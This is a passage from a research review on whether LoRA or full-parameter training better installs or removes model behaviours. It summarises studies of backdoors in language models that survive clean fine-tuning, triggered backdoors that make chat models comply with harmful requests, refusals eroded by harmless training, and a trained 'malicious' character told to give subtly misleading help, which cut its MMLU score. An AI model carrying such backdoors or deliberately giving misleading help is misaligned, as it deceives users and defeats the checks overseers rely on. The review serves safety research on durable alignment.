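In a second stage, the trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers trained another rank-64 adapter on these texts and merged the two adapters.

To test how far the characters spread, the researchers gave each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model guessed the choice from the model's answer to an ordinary user's prompt, and 25,000 such choices were used to rank the traits. Training on the loving and flourishing characters moved warm or ethical traits up the ranking and opposite traits, such as arrogance, down, although the constitutions described only desired behaviour. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving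 constitution, so the models had moved towards the same character.

The malicious character also affected performance on non-conversational tests. Its constitution included an instruction to give subtly misleading help, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent. With the loving character, the model scored 65.3 per cent.

These traits were fairly robust. Maiya and colleagues told the models in eight ways to drop any role-play, then used a classifier to predict the character from each answer. On average, the trained characters persisted better than those produced by written instructions or by steering the hidden states. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. Scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

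| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

An adapter can evidently install a character that persists when an answer opens in a different voice, and further training at the same rank made that character more robust. A harmful opening tests refusal in a similar way, but manner is probably easier to maintain than judgement. The classifier detects an answer's tone, and a model could comply with a dangerous request while keeping a loving tone.

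The breadth of these characters is also less surprising than emergent misalignment, because the training was broad. The prompts combined a general collection with questions written for each constitution, and the self-written texts varied widely. The experiment shows that LoRA can encode a broad good character when the data supply one. It does not show that training on a few narrow good examples would affect behavior as broadly as training on bad medical advice does. Since every model was trained with LoRA, it also can't show whether full-parameter training would have made the characters sturdier.

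## What later training removes

A character that survives a change of voice in mid-conversation may still disappear when someone trains the model again. How much disappears depends on the later training method, and perhaps also on the method that installed the behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns the later stage. Later training with LoRA often leaves a backdoor intact where full-parameter training weakens it, but LoRA can also erode a chat model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless.

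### Backdoors after clean training

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen study what happens to a backdoor when an unsuspecting user trains the poisoned model on clean data. The models classify sentences, and the backdoor makes them give one fixed label whenever the input contains a trigger, which is either a rare string of letters or a short sentence about a film. Full-parameter training installed the backdoor, which at first worked on more than 95 per cent of triggered inputs. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs on which it still worked after clean training.

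| Model | Trigger | Film reviews: LoRA | Film reviews: full | Product reviews: LoRA | Product reviews: full | Grammar: LoRA | Grammar: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Letters | 99.7 | 77.6 | 92.6 | 43.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| BERT | Sentence | 100 | 68.2 | 84.2 | 27.7 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | Letters | 99.7 | 13.8 | 99.9 | 46.1 | 100 | 99.9 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 87.1 | 9.4 | 98.8 | 20.3 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
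| LLaMA | Letters | 100 | 33.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 100 | 14.2 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 | 100 |

Luong and Chen took these figures from an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues (2024), whose set-up they followed. On the two review tasks, full-parameter training always left the backdoor weaker than LoRA did, though only very slightly for LLaMA on product reviews. On the grammar task, neither method had much effect. Full-parameter training is therefore better than LoRA at removing a backdoor by accident, but it does not do so reliably.

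Backdoors also survived LoRA training on clean data in a second set of experiments. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, trained poisoned RoBERTa models on clean data with LoRA and with an older type of adapter. The backdoor still worked at least 99.7 per cent of the time in all eight combinations of backdoor, adapter and task. The researchers did not run full-parameter training for comparison.

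Luong and Chen's other results count against the obvious explanation, that a low-rank update has too little room to overwrite the backdoor. On film reviews, three variants of LoRA cut the success rate of the letter-triggered backdoor in BERT to between 35 and 56 per cent, lower than full-parameter training did, though they did almost nothing against the sentence trigger. RoRA, the researchers' modified form of LoRA, cut both backdoors to between 1.5 and 17 per cent on the review tasks in all three models. It was less dependable on grammar, where one RoBERTa backdoor still worked 75 per cent of the time. These figures are the best of several runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the variants work, but a low-rank update can clearly suppress a backdoor.

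### How strong the adapter has to be

Luong and Chen put LoRA's failure down to the strength and direction of its updates, and derive a threshold for a single linear layer that gives each possible label a score. Let M be the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label. Let c be a list of numbers with 1 in the place of the correct label, −1 in the place of the attacker's label and 0 elsewhere, so that multiplying the scores by c gives the margin. For a triggered input x of length 1,

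M = c·Wx + s c·ΔWx.

Here W is the poisoned matrix, ΔW is the adapter's product BA, and s is the factor that scales it, normally α/r.

The first term is negative, because the backdoor works. It cannot fall below −‖c‖σ_pre, where σ_pre is the largest singular value of W. The backdoor's strength ρ_bd, a number between 0 and 1, expresses the term as a share of that limit, so that

c·Wx = −ρ_bd ‖c‖ σ_pre.

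The second term is the adapter's contribution. Let σ_Δ be the largest singular value of ΔW. On the same input without its trigger, the adapter favours the correct label by at least ρ_cl‖c‖σ_Δ. Adding the trigger can reduce this by at most ρ_tr‖c‖σ_Δ. Writing ρ_eff for the difference ρ_cl − ρ_tr, which has to be positive, gives

M ≥ ‖c‖ (s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre).

The correct label wins whenever the bracket is positive, which happens when s exceeds

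s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Suppose the backdoor has half its maximum strength (ρ_bd = 0.5), the adapter has an effective alignment of 0.25, and the original matrix's largest singular value is ten times the adapter's. Then s* = 2 × 10 = 20. The adapters in these experiments had an α/r of 1 or 2, which would have to be at least ten times as large to reach s*.

The published proof mistakenly assumes that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd, when the argument needs it to be at most ρ_bd. Treating ρ_bd as the exact strength, as above, fixes this. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, since an adapter that helps more than the minimum will succeed at a lower scale.

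Luong and Chen's s* is a different quantity from the threshold at which Xie and Alanwar expect an intruder dimension, but the two are related. At s*, the adapter in the example is twice as strong as the strongest direction in the original matrix, so it will be a large intruder unless it lines up with a direction that was already strong. Overpowering a backdoor this way should therefore damage other things the model has learned. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LLaMA adapter, the backdoor kept working almost perfectly at moderate scales and then collapsed, but at the highest scale accuracy on clean inputs fell too.

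RoRA avoids some of this damage by lowering the threshold. During training it randomly drops part of the original weights, so the adapter itself has to learn more of the task. It also penalises the adapter for using directions that the original matrix already uses. After training, it scales up the adapter in the top layers until the adapter's largest singular value matches that of the original matrix. If training raised ρ_eff to 1 in the example, s* would be 5, and the final scaling would bring s to 10.

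The theory doesn't explain why full-parameter training does better than ordinary LoRA. Strength is very unlikely to be the reason, because Xie and Alanwar found that full-parameter updates are spread so thinly that their strongest new direction is far weaker than an adapter's. Luong and Chen report the ratio σ_pre/σ_Δ only for LoRA. Full-parameter training may instead cancel the backdoor's own weights, a second mechanism that Luong and Chen describe but don't pursue.

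### Refusals after harmless training

Refusals are less safe from LoRA training than backdoors are, so LoRA is not simply too weak to disturb what a model already knows. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train four chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, and then gave them harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled harmful. SaLoRA is also the name of the researchers' own method, which is meant to protect refusals.

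| Model | Before | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 | SaLoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 36.5 |

LoRA made all four models less safe. Doubling the rank increased the damage in one model and reduced it in the other three, so a small adapter gives no particular protection. The training data mattered more than the rank. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on common-sense questions instead, 5.8 to 8.5 per cent of its answers were harmful at ranks from 16 to 64.

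To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful requests, paired with safe replies, from harmless ones. When they applied the same classifiers to the LoRA models, accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent at every layer. LoRA training had moved the internal features that distinguish harmful requests, and the researchers think the model's refusal mechanism no longer responded to those features.

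SaLoRA blocks this movement. For each matrix W, the researchers collect the outputs WX_h on about 300 harmful requests with safe replies, and find the 32 directions U along which those outputs are strongest. They then multiply the adapter's output by a fixed matrix

C = I − UUᵀ,

which removes anything along those directions. If U were the single direction (1, 0) and the adapter tried to add (3, 4) to the hidden state, C would let through only (0, 4). Classifiers trained on the original model stay about as accurate on a SaLoRA model, and the low rates in the table suggest that much of the damage from ordinary LoRA does pass through these few directions. SaLoRA also starts its adapters from different values, however, so the protection may not all come from C.

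Li, Si and colleagues also offer a proof that harmless training disturbs safety weights. Let W_S be the part of W that responds most to harmful requests, X the inputs from harmless examples, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the update ΔW is GXᵀ, so its overlap with the safety part is

W_S (GXᵀ)ᵀ = (W_S X) Gᵀ.

If harmless inputs activate the safety part strongly enough that the norm of W_S X exceeds some γ, then the norm of this overlap exceeds γ times the smallest singular value of G. The bound is trivial if that singular value is zero, and an overlap is not necessarily harmful. More importantly, the proof is not specific to LoRA. Full-parameter training follows the gradient GXᵀ, while LoRA follows it only as far as A and B allow, so if training on harmless data alters the safety weights, it does so under both methods.

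### When harmless data do no damage

Other researchers have repeated the experiment and found little or no erosion. Li, Liu and colleagues trained two smaller chat models with LoRA for one pass on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Llama-3.2-3B refused 82 of 100 harmful requests before training and 95 afterwards, while Qwen3-4B went from 100 to 99. Refusals collapsed only when the training data included some harmful answers, with Llama then refusing 4 requests and Qwen 6. SaLoRA hardly helped in that case, raising the figures to 16 and 12.

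The length of training explains part of the disagreement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions after every pass through the data. The models generally became less safe in the first one or two passes and then recovered. After five passes, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average. Li, Si and colleagues stopped after one pass, when the damage tends to be near its peak. But Li, Liu and colleagues also stopped after one pass, so the choice of model or the way of measuring safety must matter too.

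Safety loss is hard to measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that Llama Guard called many of these answers unsafe. A model that has only lost its ability to hold a conversation can therefore appear to have lost its safety training. Alpaca's answers are ordinary prose, so this probably doesn't explain the table above. But the researchers also found that, on Alpaca, counting refusals and counting harmful answers can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Li, Liu and colleagues counted refusals, while Li, Si and colleagues counted harmful answers.

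Full-parameter training on harmless data can do at least as much damage as LoRA. In a separate test by Li, Liu and colleagues, it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 74 to 6 per cent and that of Qwen3-4B from 100 to 22 per cent. The test reproduced a method designed to weaken refusals, so comparing these figures with the milder LoRA results wouldn't be a fair comparison of the two training methods. But the figures do show that harmless data can erode refusals even when training doesn't use adapters.

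### Why LoRA can spare a backdoor and damage refusal

Clean data never contain the trigger, so the model's response to it doesn't affect the loss, and no gradient acts directly on the backdoor. Training removes the backdoor only if it happens to change weights that the backdoor depends on. Full-parameter training changes the weights in more directions than low-rank adaptation does, so it may be more likely to do this by chance.

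Refusal is more exposed to later training because ordinary instructions activate some of the same features as harmful requests. Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of the reply, and every example in a set like Alpaca trains the model to begin by answering.

Luong and Chen's formula can illustrate the difference if the margin is redefined as the score of a refusing first word minus that of a compliant one. Later training pushes this margin down, and s* is the scale at which compliance wins. If the refusal leads by a tenth as much as the backdoor did in the earlier example, ρ is 0.05 instead of 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, s* falls from 20 to 2, which ordinary adapters reach. The numbers are invented, but they show that an adapter can be far too weak to remove a backdoor and still be strong enough to remove refusal. Rank need not be the limiting factor, since Arditi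 and colleagues showed that a rank-1 change to each matrix is enough to disable refusal.

This account is plausible, but no one has tested it directly. The backdoor results in the first table come from sentence classifiers, while the refusal results come from chat models. A direct test would put a backdoor into a chat model, train it on harmless data with each method, and track the backdoor and the refusals together.

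### Strengthening a few directions makes safety last longer

The most informative experiment on the installing stage does not use LoRA. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to align the base models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, then looked for the part of the update ΔW that made them safe. Unlike an adapter's, the updates were spread over many directions. In the Llama model with the most alignment data, the ten strongest directions of each matrix held on average 39 per cent of the update's norm, and the strongest 2,000 held 96 per cent. Yet when the researchers kept only the six strongest directions, the model still refused all 100 harmful requests in their test. For the other models, three directions were enough.

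LoX (short for low-rank extrapolation) makes those directions stronger without any further training. If U_k holds the k strongest output directions of ΔW, the new weights are

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + g U_kU_kᵀΔW.

The factor g was usually 1.25, which multiplies the chosen part of the update by 2.25 and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with k = 1, LoX would change an update's singular values from 4, 2, 1 and 1 to 9, 2, 1 and 1.

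Perin and colleagues then trained the models on new data, with and without LoX. The attack success rate was 0 for all four models in the table before this training. Each cell gives the percentage afterwards, first without LoX and then with it.

| Model and number of alignment examples | Mathematics | Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 47 → 13 | 69 → 56 | 69.3 → 81.3 |
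| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 11 → 0 | 32 → 9 | 84.3 → 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 12 → 10 | 80 → 77 | 48.3 → 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 22 → 10 | 69 → 66 | 36.6 → 3.3 |

The second Llama model was also trained on two more datasets. LoX cut its rate from 52 to 7 per cent after training on another set of harmless instructions, and from 63 to 9 per cent after training on another set of harmful examples.

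The gains are uneven. LoX made the first Llama model less safe after harmful training, and it barely helped Mistral after training on Alpaca. The last column averages three runs whose results varied widely. With LoX, the second Llama model scored 12, 38 and 77. In longer training on mathematics at higher learning rates, the benefit disappeared at the highest rate. LoX also lowered the second Llama model's helpfulness before any later training, from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. At a slightly higher g, the model answered harmful requests with broken sentences.

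Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that low-rank alignment is fragile because it is low-rank. The safety that DPO installed with a high-rank update already depended on a few directions. Strengthening only those directions made it last longer, and worked better than strengthening the whole update. With g at 1, the second Llama model's rate after harmful training was 7.3 per cent when the researchers strengthened 100 directions, 46.7 per cent when they strengthened six, and 84.7 per cent when they strengthened all of them, which was no better than with no strengthening. The hundreds of weaker directions that an ordinary adapter could not hold seem to have contributed nothing to durability here.

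This does not show that an adapter would have installed lasting safety, because the six directions came from a large update and LoRA might learn different ones or give them less strength. LoX suggests that a durable adapter would need strength in the right directions, and that a higher rank would not substitute for it.

Perin and colleagues argue that safety erodes because later training counteracts the strongest alignment directions. Their evidence is that those directions make up a smaller share of the total update afterwards. In the second Llama model, the share held by the top ten fell from 0.39 to 0.22. But the share would fall even if later training left those directions untouched. If the alignment update has a norm of 10, of which the top directions hold 3.9, adding a later update of norm 15 at right angles to it brings the total norm to about 18, and the share falls to about 0.22.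 The measurement therefore can't show whether later training weakened the alignment update or only added other changes to it.

### What happens to behaviours installed through LoRA

*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to install backdoors with benign purposes. When a developer puts a trigger in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), the model refuses harmful requests, adopts a certain style, identifies its maker or gives restricted answers. With 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples, all four models tested showed the safety behaviour every time the trigger was present, and at most 2 per cent of the time without it.

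The researchers then trained the models further. General instruction data often left the behaviours in place, while programming data, which resemble the original training less, weakened some of them. In some models, the safety behaviour was more sensitive than the others. When a behaviour weakened, its trigger usually worked less often, and the models did not start to misbehave in new ways. Li, Zhao and colleagues add that the behaviours last best when the later data contain no competing system prompts.

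This shows that behaviour installed with LoRA can survive further training. It is weaker evidence about ordinary refusals. A behaviour that depends on a special trigger is protected in the same way as a malicious backdoor, because later data that never include the trigger do not directly change it. An ordinary refusal has to hold on every harmful request, without a trigger. The greater sensitivity of the safety behaviour is therefore a mild warning, but without models trained by full-parameter updates for comparison, we cannot tell whether the adapter was responsible.

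Malicious behaviours installed through adapters can also survive later training. Li, Liu and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA to install a backdoor in five models that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then gave the models a brief round of refusal training. In four of the five, the backdoor worked at least as often afterwards, with success rates of 72 to 100 per cent. In the chat version of Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 56 to 6 per cent. The increases in the other models mean little, since each amounts to only one to four of 50 test requests. The drop in Qwen is clear, but the installation method doesn't explain it, because all five models had the same kind of adapter. For another backdoor, aimed at models that operate a computer, the researchers could not install the behaviour effectively with LoRA and switched to full-parameter training, so that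 case doesn't show whether behaviour installed with LoRA is easy to remove.

### Training safety back in

Zhang and colleagues made chat models unsafe, then tried to restore their safety with six methods: LoRA, three related adapter methods, and two forms of preference training, DPO and ORPO. They ran this second stage on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

DPO was generally the best at restoring safety, though it somewhat reduced Llama's general ability. It was not the best for Llama models that LoRA or its memory-saving variant had made unsafe. If adapters made only superficial changes, we would expect DPO to work particularly well on those models. But the fine-tuning methods that made the models unsafe also differed in how unsafe they made them, so this exception is only weak evidence that the changes go deeper.

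Most of the methods had failed to make Gemma unsafe, and further safety training with LoRA or ORPO increased the share of unsafe answers from these still-safe models. Retraining a safe model as a precaution may therefore make it less safe. The effect of safety training also depended on the data, with one public dataset working much better than another.

The researchers also put Llama through five alternating rounds of harmful and safety training. Both kinds of training had a little less effect with each round, and the model's general ability declined slightly. Each stage seems to have left some effects that the next did not remove.

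These results don't show whether safety trained through adapters is weaker, because all four supervised methods train adapters and the two preference methods also change the loss.

### Whether alignment springs back regardless of method

One proposed explanation for lost safety would make the choice of method almost irrelevant. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2025), which Vishnubhotla and colleagues mention among the possible causes, proposes that the original model resists being aligned, a property it calls elasticity. On this account, pretraining uses far more text than alignment, so the aligned model stays close to its pretrained state and tends to return there when new training disturbs it.

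The reasoning treats a model as a compressed record of all its training data. When new data take up space, the record of each earlier dataset loses accuracy roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance that barely affected the model's general knowledge of language would affect its alignment about 10,000 times as much. Because this calculation depends only on the amounts of data, it predicts erosion after both LoRA and full-parameter training, provided that the model learned equally well from the same examples under either method.

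Perin and colleagues' results fit what elasticity implies about the quantity of data. They aligned Llama-2-7B with four different amounts of data and then trained each version on mathematics. The attack success rate afterwards was 53 per cent with 22,500 alignment examples, 32 with 32,800, 36 with 45,000 and 15 with 65,600. Safety generally lasted better with more alignment data, though not at every step. The recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed fits less well, because elasticity implies that more harmless training should not restore safety. Nor does elasticity explain why Gemma stays safe in experiments where similar models do not. It is best taken as a general reason why a little alignment is easy to lose, which means the loss can be explained without LoRA.

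### The same behaviour under the same later training

None of these studies installs the same safety behaviour with LoRA and with full-parameter training and then gives both models the same later training. This is the central gap in the evidence on removal. Luong and Chen keep the installing stage fixed and vary the later one. Li, Zhao and colleagues install everything with LoRA, and Perin and colleagues never install safety with an adapter. Shuttleworth and colleagues use sequences of tasks that change both stages at once. Petrowitsch and colleagues and Kumar come closest, because they trained the same backdoor with both methods, but they did not train the models further. Training those pairs of models on clean data would be an easy first step.

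For refusals, the experiment needs four runs. Let E(i, l) be the fall in a model's refusal rate when method i installed the refusals and method l did the later training. The quantity of interest is

E(LoRA, l) − E(full, l),

worked out once with LoRA as the later method and once with full-parameter training. If it is positive both times, and larger than the variation between random seeds, refusals installed through LoRA are easier to remove. Researchers should merge the first adapter into the weights before the later stage, so that a second round of LoRA doesn't reuse the same matrices.

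Researchers would do better to match the models on their initial refusal margin, not just their initial refusal rate. The margin is the average gap in log-probability between a refusing and a complying first word, and researchers should also check that it is similar on unfamiliar requests. A refusal rate near 100 per cent does not show how narrow the margin is. The two Llama-2-7B models in the LoX table both began with an attack success rate of zero, but after the same training on mathematics, one had a rate of 47 per cent and the other 11 per cent.

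The competing explanations predict different results. As with resistance to jailbreaks, a gap caused by low rank should shrink as the rank rises. If the gap depends instead on strength in a few directions, scaling up a finished low-rank adapter should close it without changing the rank, up to the point where the model starts to break down. Elasticity predicts no gap between models that have learned equally well from the same data.
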